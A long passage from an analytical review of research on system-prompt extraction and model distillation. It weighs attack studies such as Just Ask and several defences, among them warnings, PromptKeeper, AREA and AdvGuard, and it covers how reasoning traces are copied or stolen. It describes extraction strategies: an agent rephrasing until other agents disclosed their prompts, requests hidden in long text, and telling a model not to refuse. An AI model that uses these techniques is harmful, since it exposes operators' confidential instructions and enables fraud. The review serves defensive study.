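In *Just Ask*, whose results date from January 2026, Zheng and colleagues used a coding agent to extract system prompts. They first asked Claude Code for its own prompt, which it disclosed. Claude Code then sought the prompts of its four helper agents, which refused at first but disclosed them after it changed its approach. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

The researchers next gave their agent up to 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models. It chose among its 28 strategies with the formula described in the previous section and updated a strategy's score after each attempt. It wrote new requests, but the list of strategies stayed fixed, so it learned only which ones suited a particular model. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, the agent reached a similarity of 0.87 in five attempts, while an agent that picked strategies at random needed ten. In another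 test, with three runs on each of six models, it did better than an agent without strategies on five models and slightly worse on Mistral Large.

The researchers did not have the true prompts for most of the 41 models, so they measured how consistent the answers were. They calculated the similarity between two answers to the same strategy and between answers to different strategies, then averaged the two figures. An average of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction, and all 41 models passed. Only 30 would have passed at a threshold of 0.8, and 19 at 0.85. The records behind these figures look incomplete. According to a note to the full results, the researchers recorded the same-strategy score for just two models, yet the table lists one for all 41.

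StepFun's Step3 model named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the extraction strategy. At least two of those answers were wrong, but the model still counted as a success because its average consistency was 0.77. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer at least once. The researchers attribute this to training on other companies' outputs. That is plausible, but it also means those answers didn't come from an accurate system prompt.

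Only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, produced text that the researchers classed as verbatim. Twelve gave detailed descriptions with specific rules. The other 28 gave little beyond a basic identity and general principles such as helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm, which models can describe from their training whether or not a prompt mentions them. The agent's longest conversation, with GPT-5.2-Codex, ended in a template that the agent had requested as a fictional example. The researchers counted this as an extraction too.

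The agent reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' APIs. API customers normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of these models may have had no hidden prompt to extract. *Just Ask* reports 100% success, but its evidence for most models shows only that they describe themselves fairly consistently.

The evidence is better where a reference text existed. The agent's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the text published by Grok's developer, xAI. Its version of the prompt for one of Claude Code's helpers scored 0.94 against a copy that somebody had recovered by unpacking the program. The agent also attacked two coding assistants whose source code is public, 15 times each, and scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. It scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on three closed products (Cursor's agent,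 Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI), but the paper's description of that test doesn't include the source of the true prompts.

### Warnings in the prompt

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether a warning in the system prompt helps prevent extraction, in their tests of four newer models with known prompts. Some prompts had no warning, some had one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and some had about 2,500 characters describing the attack strategies and telling the model to refuse. The table gives the similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt.

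| Model | No warning | One sentence | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The one-sentence warning reduced the average score by 6%, and the detailed one by 18%. The researchers conclude that neither protects completely, because every score stayed above 0.5. But a score of 0.5 may not indicate a leak. The hidden prompts were largely general principles and lists of forbidden subjects, which a model could roughly describe without consulting its prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests on screen-operating agents, failed direct requests also scored above 0.5, though possibly with a different embedding model. If an answer that leaks nothing would score 0.5 here too, the detailed warning removed about 60%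 of the real leakage and the single sentence about 20%. The detailed warning also lists the attacks that the agent was going to use, which an operator facing a new attack couldn't do.

### Live and laboratory results compared

The 89% leakage rate in the survey is close to the best laboratory results from 2023 and well above some later ones, such as the 41% that Das and colleagues obtained for role prompts on GPT-4.1. Newer models may resist a single request better, but this doesn't necessarily protect a live application from someone who makes many requests.

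The survey counted an application as leaking if any request worked. If an attacker tries 20 requests on each application, and each request has an independent 10% chance of working, at least one will work on about 88% of applications. A laboratory study that averages over requests would report a 10% success rate, which would make the same applications look fairly safe.

The studies also count different things as a leak. Das and colleagues required a similarity of 0.9. The agent in *Just Ask* didn't reach that threshold on any of the five production assistants without borrowing requests from an earlier attack. The survey required two reviewers to recognise a stable leak but reports no measure of how complete the recovered prompts were, so some of the 1,064 applications may have revealed their full prompt and others only a summary.

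The targets also differ. Anybody can build an application on GPT Store or Coze, and many developers were unaware that their prompts could leak. A company with its own engineers may add filters, keep important rules in ordinary software and close suspicious accounts. The survey is therefore a better guide to applications on such platforms than to a bank's chatbot. The owner of the refund assistant also can't use it to estimate how likely a fraudster is to get the right limit, because none of these live studies measured how often the numbers in an extracted prompt were correct.

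## Tests of ways to keep a system prompt secret

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. About half of the leaking applications in the survey of 1,200 had one. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested such a sentence on two small models with downloadable weights. It stopped 18% of direct extraction requests but no attempts to reconstruct the prompt from ordinary answers, where the model has nothing to refuse. The low rate against direct requests is more puzzling, because the models had a clear instruction and usually did not follow it.

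### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention. Before producing each new token, the model gives every earlier token a relevance score, *r*, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The conversion is called softmax:

share of token *i* = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

Suppose a word in the warning scores 4, a word in the attacker's request scores 6, and a word about the shop's tone scores −2. Each word gets attention in proportion to the exponential of its score. The exponentials are about 54.6, 403.4 and 0.1, so the warning word gets 12% of the attention, the request word gets 88%, and the tone word gets almost none. The request word gets more than seven times as much attention as the warning word, although its score is only one and a half times as high.

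To measure this in real models, the researchers defined a defence attention ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here *A_def* is the average attention that the answer's tokens give to each token of the warning, and *A_adv* is the same average for the attacker's request. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention, and the invented example has a ratio of 0.12. The researchers tested each of three open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on all 200,000 combinations of 10 system prompts, 200 extraction requests and 100 warnings. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even at the first token of the answer. The researchers call this shift towards the request *attention drift*. The warning and request tokens looked much alike in the early stages of the attention calculation, but a clear gap appeared in the relevance scores, and softmax widened it.

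The measured gap was much smaller than the one in the example. In successful attacks on Llama 3.1, the non-negative scores averaged 0.73 for the request and 0.63 for the warning. By the researchers' formula, using the averages for the three models, a request token got only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much attention as a warning token, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.38 to 0.46. Averages can hide larger gaps in individual attacks, but these averages don't suggest that the models generally ignored the warning.

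Low attention to the warning may also be a result of compliance rather than a cause, because the ratio comes from the model's last layer and earlier layers may already have determined whether the model will comply. An association in three small open models also doesn't establish the cause of leaks in frontier models, which are far larger and whose attention outsiders cannot observe.

### Added instructions and decoys

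Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare defences. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction requests for each of the three models, and about 100 ordinary requests for each prompt. GPT-4.1 rates from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt an attack revealed, and separately how well the system answered ordinary requests. A defence that made the refund assistant refuse every request would protect the prompt but score badly on ordinary requests.

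Four of the defences add text to the prompt. One scatters rare words around the real instructions, and another puts a long, meaningless passage before them. A third adds a decoy, such as an instruction to play a superhero, for attackers to extract instead. The last tells the model not to quote more than about 20 words. On Llama 3.1, their leakage scores ranged from 5.6 to 7.1, while an ordinary warning scored 6.1. The decoy scored 6.2, so it seems to have seldom diverted an attack.

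### Checking the answer before the user sees it

An operator can also check the model's answers before releasing them. Das and colleagues propose a filter that replaces an answer with a refusal if it contains the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tried a similar filter, which looked for any five words in a row from the prompt, and concluded that such filters are insufficient. Comparing meanings instead of words catches more paraphrases, but Jiang and colleagues found that their comparison could miss a French translation of an English prompt because it used an embedding model trained mostly on English.

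PromptKeeper, their own defence, doesn't compare the answer with the prompt at all. It calculates how probable the model found its own answer, on average per token:

M(y) = (1/n) Σ log P(yₖ | s + u + y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *n* the number of tokens in the answer *y*. Before launch, the operator records typical values of *M* for answers written with the prompt and for answers to unrelated questions written without it. PromptKeeper then checks which group each new answer resembles. If the answer looks like a leak, the system discards it and writes another, using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only generic instructions.

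A refusal gives information away, which is a reason to write a new answer instead. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant that had a secret limit of 100 words. The attacker asked it to repeat sentences that each stated a different limit. One version of the assistant returned nothing when it detected a leak, so it repeated the wrong guesses but not those close to 100. The version with a dummy prompt repeated every sentence. A fraudster could search for the refund assistant's $200 limit in the same way if its filter answered leaks with a refusal.

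Researchers tested PromptKeeper on Llama 3.1 with 79 system prompts from the GPT Store, scoring the similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt out of 100. Direct attacks averaged 91 without a defence, 90 with a warning and 73 with PromptKeeper, the same as when the model had no system prompt to leak. When attackers reconstructed the prompt from ordinary answers, PromptKeeper lowered the score from 91 to 85, compared with 83 when there was no system prompt.

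PromptKeeper did much worse on LeakBench. Its leakage score on the same Llama model was 5.9, hardly better than a warning's, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary answers to realistic prompts vary widely, so PromptKeeper misclassifies many of them as leaks. That would account for the lost quality but not for the leaks it missed. The leakage score also depends heavily on the model, and was 2.5 on Mistral. Part of the problem is that PromptKeeper is designed to treat dependence on the prompt as a sign of leakage. An assistant doing its job also gives answers that depend on the prompt, as the refund assistant does when it approves a $150 claim.

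### Replacing the text with learned vectors

Another group of defences removes the readable prompt from the model's input. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, before doing anything else with it. An operator who controls the model can skip the text and supply vectors that correspond to no words. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) start with random vectors and adjust them to minimise

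Σ ℓ(s, s′, u)

where *s* is the original prompt, *s′* its replacement, and *ℓ* measures how much the model's answers to a question *u* differ under the two. The sum runs over a set of sample questions. The finished vectors should make the model behave as before, yet leave it no instructions to recite.

Pape and colleagues also tried replacing the system prompt with ordinary tokens, which an operator could paste into any prompt. The results looked like gibberish but still revealed the original instructions. The replacement for an instruction to reply in a pirate accent included the words "Speak pirate tone". When the researchers penalised readable text, the replacement imitated the original less well. The vector version's answers matched the original's about as closely as two runs of the original matched each other. Even an attacker who had both the model and the vectors recovered only scattered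 words.

However, most of the prompts in these experiments were only about ten tokens long. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related method, SysVec, which inserts vectors into the model's middle layers. On LeakBench's longer prompts, both methods nearly eliminated leakage but made ordinary answers considerably worse.

Yang and colleagues prove that such replacement vectors need at least log *N* / log *L* numbers in total to stand in for any of *N* prompts that all produce different behaviour, where *L* is how many distinct values each number can take. The theorem is sound but doesn't explain the loss of quality. A vocabulary of 100,000 allows about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of 4,000 tokens. If each number can take 1,000 values, the minimum for all of these texts is about 6,700 numbers, which is fewer than two vectors contain.

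The choice of sample questions is a more likely cause. For LeakBench, Yang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to train the replacement vectors in Pape and colleagues' method. TruthfulQA contains no refund requests, so training on it does little to make the vectors preserve a refund limit. An operator who trained them on real customer messages might get better results than those in LeakBench, though a rule that applies once in 10,000 conversations could still be lost.

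ProxyPrompt, by Zhuang and colleagues, also replaces the text of the system prompt with vectors. Their paper, published at the ACL conference in 2026, reports that it protected 94.70% of 264 combinations of model and system prompt, compared with 42.80% for the next best defence. Yang and colleagues did not include ProxyPrompt in LeakBench, so we can't tell from these percentages whether it beats the methods tested there.

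### AREA and the cost of secrecy

Yang and colleagues designed a defence, AREA (attention re-anchoring), to keep the original prompt and make the model follow the warning. They place eight learned vectors directly after the warning. They train these vectors to shift attention from the user's message to the warning at the first token of the answer, to make the model give a fixed refusal to extraction requests, and to leave its answers to ordinary questions unchanged. Training used 200 general questions and 20 attacks, and took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end chip. The two methods that replace the text took 12 to 39 minutes, depending on the method and the model.

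The researchers also trained versions that each left out one of the goals. Without the attention goal, leakage rose, and the model sometimes began with a refusal and then complied anyway. This is stronger evidence for attention drift than the original association, because the researchers changed the attention and the outcome changed with it. But they ran this test on one small model, and dropping the refusal training raised leakage slightly more than dropping the attention goal did.

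The table gives the LeakBench scores for the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Rare words around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Meaningless passage before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Decoy prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Limit on quotation | 7.09 | 7.59 |
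| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Prompt obfuscation with vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

AREA scores about half a point lower on quality than a warning does, but it removes most of the measured leakage. The result deserves some caution because the same team designed both the benchmark and AREA. Still, the margin is large, and AREA also had the best balance of quality and secrecy on the other models the team tried, including two with more than 70 billion parameters. A company that valued secrecy above everything else could still prefer SysVec.

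The loss of quality matters most for prompts with many rules. Yang and colleagues built three agents on a 30-billion-parameter model. Prompt obfuscation worked well for an agent with a short prompt about its personality, but badly damaged one with a long list of rules. AREA kept both working about as well as they had without a defence. The refund assistant is more like the agent with the long list of rules, and if it fails to apply its refund limit, that could cost the shop more than a leaked prompt.

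LeakBench's attacks all try to make the model disclose its prompt. None reconstructs the prompt from ordinary answers, and AREA offers little protection against that method because it is designed to leave those answers unchanged.

### Attackers who know the defence

To test AREA against attackers who had studied it, Yang and colleagues wrote 120 new requests aimed at its likely weak points. Some imitated the warning's wording to compete with it for the model's attention. Others buried the request under a long harmless text, asked for the prompt in code, or told the model not to begin with its usual refusal. Average leakage was between 6.1 and 7.5 without a defence and no higher than 1.3 with AREA. When the attacker also had the model's weights and used them to optimise the request against a substitute prompt, the score was 2.4 with AREA and 8.0 without a defence.

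They then let a language model revise its attacks for 100 rounds, with five attempts per round. When the model could judge its progress only from the target's answers, leakage under AREA rose slowly but stayed well below the undefended level. The researchers then picked the best of the same attempts by comparing them with the true prompt. AREA was clearly weaker by this measure, with similarity of meaning reaching about 0.67. The average attack against a warning alone scored roughly the same, but this compares AREA's worst cases with the warning's average.

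Yang and colleagues call this last test an upper bound, because real attackers don't have the true prompt to compare with. They also note that most of the leaked text was paraphrase. But a fraudster doesn't need the original wording of the shop's refund limit, and can check a suspected limit with a claim or two. Retraining AREA to put less weight on ordinary answers reduced the leakage again, but also reduced usefulness somewhat.

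### Operators who rent their model

Our shop could use almost none of these defences because it rents its model through an API. The methods that insert vectors require control of the model's inputs or internal layers, and training the vectors requires the model's weights. PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the answer, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Yang and colleagues assume that the platform hosting the applications will install their defence. A shop that runs a downloadable model on its own servers could install it there, but a shop that rents its model has to wait for its supplier to do so.

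Zheng and colleagues call the 18% reduction from their long warning the practical upper bound for protection through the prompt in this situation. Two warnings are too few to establish an upper bound, and there are other ways to choose a prompt's wording. *PSM* (2025), for example, treats the wording of a protected prompt as an optimisation problem, with usefulness as a constraint, and needs no access to the model's internals. In the case study with three agents, the software accepted only text, so Yang and colleagues converted AREA's vectors into ordinary tokens and still reduced leakage substantially. Someone renting a model could train such tokens on a downloadable model and paste them into the rented model's prompt, but the case study didn't test whether the protection would carry over.

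Renters can also screen messages before they reach the model. *Proxy Barrier* has a second model repeat each message. If the second model does anything else, the message probably contains an instruction that overrides other instructions, and the system blocks it. The paper reports up to 98.8% effectiveness. However, the check would probably let through the questions used in reconstruction, because a polite question about what the assistant can do is easy to repeat.

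*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* introduces AdvGuard, a system that looks at whole conversations. One classifier checks each message by itself. AdvGuard also links each message to the most similar earlier one, and a second classifier checks the resulting pattern for signs that someone keeps rephrasing the same request. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attacks in mixed traffic and added about 33 milliseconds per message. When the attack methods PLeak and LeakAgent adapted their requests to AdvGuard's responses, they recovered an exact prompt at most 1% of the time.

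AdvGuard's false alarm rate reached 3.4% in some tests, which is high for a business with few attackers. If a shop received 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, AdvGuard would block about 340 honest messages at that rate. It also follows one session at a time and doesn't cover attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

### Assuming that the prompt will be read

Operators can instead write the prompt as though customers could see it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito concluded in 2023 that "prompts are not secrets", and OWASP advises operators not to put credentials in the prompt or rely on it for enforcement. The security company FireTail (2025) also recommends controls separate from the language model.

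The case for keeping secrets out of the prompt is very strong for credentials. About 17 applications in the survey had keys or similar secrets in their prompts. Moving a key out of the prompt completely removes the risk of an attacker extracting it from there, without making the system's answers worse. No defence on LeakBench comes close to that level of protection. Tools also need their own protection, because prompts can leak. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, where attackers could use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files. Restricting what the tool could read would have prevented this, whereas hiding the prompt would only have made the tool harder to find.

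If the shop moved its refund rules into the payment software, a thief who extracted the whole prompt would learn at most that a limit exists, not what it is. The shop could also change the limit without editing the prompt, whereas AREA needs new training for each new prompt.

Some rules can't be moved out of the prompt and into software. A rule about how to calm an angry customer, or when a medical question is too serious for a chatbot, requires the model's judgement, so the model has to receive it in some form. Moving the rules also doesn't help a company like OpenEvidence that regards the wording of its prompt as valuable. Such a company has reason to pay for the stronger defences and to avoid declaring its prompt public, which would undermine a trade-secret claim.

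## Experiments on copying a model from its answers

Even if an operator keeps a system prompt entirely secret, someone could still copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model (the *student*) on the answers of another (the *teacher*). The copier doesn't have to calculate the teacher's weights, so the obstacles to recovering them exactly don't apply.

### How distillation works

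The copier usually starts with a pretrained language model that they can download, and chooses inputs that require the skills they want to copy. To copy a fine-tuned refund assistant, they might write several thousand claims for different products and amounts, some from polite customers and some from angry ones. They send these claims to the assistant and store its answers. They then train the downloaded model, adjusting its weights to make the assistant's answers more probable. Finally, they test it on claims that were not used in training.

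If the API returns probabilities for all possible tokens, the student can learn from the whole list. For each token of the answer, training minimises

L = −Σ p_T(i) log p_S(i)

where *p_T(i)* and *p_S(i)* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *i*. Suppose that for a $190 claim the teacher gives 70% to approving, 28% to passing the case to an employee and 2% to refusing. The text of the answer shows only an approval, while the probabilities also show that the claim came close to needing an employee. Copiers often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the three figures become 56%, 35% and 9%, so the less likely answers have more influence on the student. *Caliber* (2026), which studies APIs that return scores, explains that this extra information lets a student learn from far fewer examples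 than it would need with bare answers.

Most chat services return only text. The copier then minimises

L = −Σ log P_S(yₖ | x + y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where *x* is the input and *y* is the teacher's answer. Developers use the same loss for ordinary fine-tuning, with answers that people wrote.

A final answer may show very little of how the teacher reached it. Suppose a customer who bought two kettles for $240 and has already returned one asks for all the money back, and the teacher's answer is that the shop will refund $120. A student trained on that answer isn't shown where the number came from. The reasoning trace would include the earlier return, the division by two and the comparison with the $200 limit, and the student could learn each step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an association of AI developers, counts copying reasoning among the most urgent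 forms of the problem.

A copier can also ask the teacher for grades. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This corrects the student's own mistakes, which the teacher's answers may not address. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports of rivals using closed models in this way. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent this, because a grade can be a single number. *JudgeStealer* (2026) tries to copy the ability to judge, which would give the copier its own grader.

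### From simple classifiers to chatbots

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues gave the first formal account of copying a model through its prediction API. They copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks closely with a moderate number of queries, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

Other researchers then trained copies of image classifiers, translation systems and services built on BERT, an early language model. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which copies trained with carefully chosen queries outperformed the originals on certain benchmarks.

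General-purpose chatbots looked harder to copy at first. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on rented models, cites an influential finding that student models mostly picked up a chatbot's style and rarely its factual accuracy or abilities. More recent experiments have focused on reasoning about problems with checkable answers, and have trained the student on more than finished replies.

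### Copying the reasoning of commercial models

Developers of commercial models usually hide the full reasoning trace and show a summary. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained an "inverter" model to reconstruct a full trace from a question, an answer and a summary. For training data, they took 10,000 questions that DeepSeek's R1, a downloadable model, had answered with its reasoning visible, and had another model summarise the reasoning. They then put 10,000 other questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, ran its answers and summaries through the inverter, and trained student models on the result. The queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28.

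The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, which contains competition mathematics problems, and on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. Both student models had seven to eight billion parameters.

| What the student learned from | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
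| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with reconstructed traces | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's answers and visible traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| *GPT-5.4 mini itself* | 91.4 | 85.1 | 91.4 | 85.1 |

The reconstructed traces were much better training material than the answers and summaries they came from. Training on those answers and summaries usually made the students worse. After training on the traces, Qwen reached 83% of its teacher's score on MATH500, but it had already scored 78% of the teacher's score before training. The share of the original gap that training closed is a fairer measure. For Qwen, it was about a quarter on both MATH500 and JEEBench. For Llama, it was 21% on MATH500 and 5% on JEEBench.

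The row for R1 weakens the result further. Anyone can download R1 and train a student on its visible traces without querying OpenAI, and students trained this way matched or beat the copies of GPT-5.4 mini in three of the four columns. R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini, so there was little to gain from copying the commercial model. The method had a clearer advantage when the researchers built the inverter from a much weaker model's traces. Qwen then scored 31.6% on JEEBench with the reconstructed traces and 19.7% with the weak model's own, though 31.6% is only about three points above the untrained student's score.

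More queries helped. With 15,000, which cost roughly $260, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500, closing nearly half the gap. On a programming test, however, the reconstructed traces from 10,000 queries did not change Qwen's score and slightly lowered Llama's.

These students stopped training after distillation, which a real competitor probably would not do. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with known answers usually improved a small model more than distillation did, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either alone. Their explanation uses the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, which for independent attempts is

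1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct answer that the student produces. If the student solves a hard problem in 0.1% of attempts, 64 attempts will include a correct answer only 6% of the time. If distillation raises the success rate to 2%, the figure is 73%, and reinforcement learning has something to work with. The distilled traces don't have to match the teacher's reasoning, or even teach the student to solve the problem reliably.

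The researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They gave each model's answers and summaries to a small, untrained "expander" that wrote plausible full traces, then trained a three-billion-parameter student on these traces. For Claude and GPT, they had obtained the real hidden traces with an extraction method that they disclosed to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well as students trained on the real traces. Google had already blocked the extraction method, so the researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini.

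This is good evidence that summaries can leak enough information to train a small model in mathematics. But all the tests were in mathematics, and a student model with three billion parameters may be too small to use whatever else the full traces contain.

### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Copying a fine-tuned model takes less work because the copy only has to handle a narrow task. For the refund assistant, a few thousand claims cover most of what it does. At the average price Zhang and colleagues paid per query, 20,000 answers would cost about $350, whereas our invented shop paid experts $80,000 to grade 20,000 conversations.

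Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical model Meditron-7B for about $12. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical collections and kept 25,000 harmless questions and answers. They used these to train the student model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a small adapter, on one chip. They report that the student's answers to harmless medical questions closely matched Meditron's in meaning. This doesn't show that its medical advice was equally good, because similar answers can still differ in a dose.

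A copier may not know what the original developer trained the model on. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers first extracted instructions resembling the private training data, then collected the target's answers to 5,040 of them. A student model trained on these pairs recovered much of the target's performance on its special task. The test favoured the copier because the researchers chose the extracted instructions most similar to the real training data, which an outsider could not do. Planting misleading examples in the target's training data beforehand added only a modest gain.

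The copier's biggest advantage may be knowing which base model the developer started from. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *StolenLoRA* with image classifiers that used adapters. They knew only the names of the categories, such as species of birds, so they had a language model write descriptions and an image generator turn these into pictures. They queried the target mainly about pictures that their copy classified with low confidence or put in a different category from the intended one. The table gives the copy's accuracy after 10,000 queries as a share of the target's accuracy.

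| What the target classifies | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83% | 57% |
| Everyday objects | 95% | 69% |
| Indoor scenes | 97% | 76% |
| Food | 88% | 49% |
| Flowers | 89% | 62% |

In the paper's detailed results, the best score with different base models is 76%, although the abstract presents the 97% figure as if it held for them too. Language models may behave differently from image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies because a copier who starts from the same base model has to reproduce only what the adapter changed.

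Keeping the name of the base model secret may not help much. *From Models to Services* describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when it doesn't know the system prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest deploying several different adapters for the same task to make copying harder, but they did only preliminary tests of this.

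### Matching a score, matching behaviour and having the weights

Research on model extraction distinguishes accuracy, which is how often the copy is right, from fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. If the original and the copy each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, they could still disagree on 20, because they may fail on different ones. The copies of GPT-5.4 mini were tested for accuracy. A rival who wants a good product needs little more than accuracy, and may even prefer a copy that avoids the original's errors.

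A fraudster who wants to rehearse on a copy of the refund assistant needs fidelity, particularly for claims near the limit. A student that agrees with the original on 98% of ordinary claims could still learn a limit of $180 because few of the training claims were between $180 and $200.

A stolen model behaves exactly like the original on every question. If the shop had trained its model to treat one rare product differently, the stolen model would do so too, while a distilled copy would learn the exception only if the copier had asked about that product. A student model can also improve in one subject but not another, as Qwen did in mathematics but not programming. A benchmark score alone is therefore weak evidence that a company has copied a model's abilities in general, and no evidence that it has the weights.

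### What copies inherit and lose

Jahan and Sun also asked their models for dangerous help, such as forged prescriptions. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86% of these requests, compared with 66% for the medical teacher and 46% for the student model before training. They conclude that distillation transfers medical skill but not safety training.

The copy was clearly less safe, but it mainly lost safeguards that Llama 3 had before the experiment rather than the teacher's, since the teacher was already less safe than the untrained student. Training on 25,000 helpful answers with no refusals might have had this effect whoever wrote the answers. A comparison with a student trained on medical answers from another source would have helped to settle this.

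A copier can collect the teacher's refusals along with its other answers. *Let Them Steal* cites a 2024 method that preserved both a model's abilities and its safety properties. The loss of safeguards therefore depends partly on the copier's choices. Distillation does not copy filters that run separately from the teacher, because it copies only the teacher's answers, so a copier who wanted equivalent filters would have to build them.

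Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cybersecurity, "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which distillation transfers and the student model can apply to knowledge it already has. If this is right, a developer can't make distillation safe just by training its model to refuse questions about weapons.

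The explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that distilled students become able to solve problems they almost never solved before. But Anthropic doesn't report the size of the effect, identify the models or specify what it meant by "little", and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. The programming results of Zhang and colleagues are some evidence against the explanation, since better reasoning in mathematics didn't carry over even to a neighbouring subject. However, their students were small and they used only 10,000 exchanges.

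### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, tested whether hiding exact reasoning traces makes a difference, using training material on coding and defensive security. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

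Javaheri and colleagues found almost no difference after reinforcement learning, possibly because their students learned from expanded summaries. O'Shei doesn't mention an expansion step in describing OpenAI's test, and Zhang and colleagues found that raw summaries worked terribly as training data until the inverter rewrote them. Long coding tasks may also depend more on details that a summary leaves out. Summaries probably slow down a copier who trains on them directly, but OpenAI's result doesn't show that they would stop one who expands them first.

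Hidden reasoning traces can also be stolen directly. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Xint disclosed a flaw that let researchers recover traces by moving them between OpenAI models. OpenAI says that in its own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Its defences include a classifier that looks for reasoning in the model's requests to tools, and a rule that discards earlier reasoning when somebody edits the conversation before it. These figures measure the theft of exact traces, which copying a model from its answers and summaries doesn't require.

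Hiding the full reasoning trace also has drawbacks for honest users. O'Shei objects that customers are charged for reasoning tokens they cannot read, and that a trace is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. A readable trace could, for example, warn a company that its agent is about to delete the wrong files. However, Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries can keep passwords and other secrets in a trace from reaching the user, so hiding the full text has some value beyond protecting against distillation.

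### Answers designed to teach less

Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token. Normally it picks tokens according to their probabilities. With the defence, the probability of choosing token *i* is proportional to

exp(log p_T(i) / τ + λΔᵢ)

where *τ* is the temperature, *Δᵢ* estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, with *Δ* at −1 for the first and +1 for the second. With *λ* at 0.5 and *τ* at 1, the teacher picks the first token 36% of the time and the second 64%.

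The developer doesn't know what student a copier will use, so it estimates the harm on a substitute, called the proxy. It makes a second version of the proxy by moving the weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at some task, such as school mathematics. A token gets a higher *Δ* if the worse version assigns it a higher probability than the original does. The developer then has to run both versions once for every token of an answer, which adds a manageable amount of computation.

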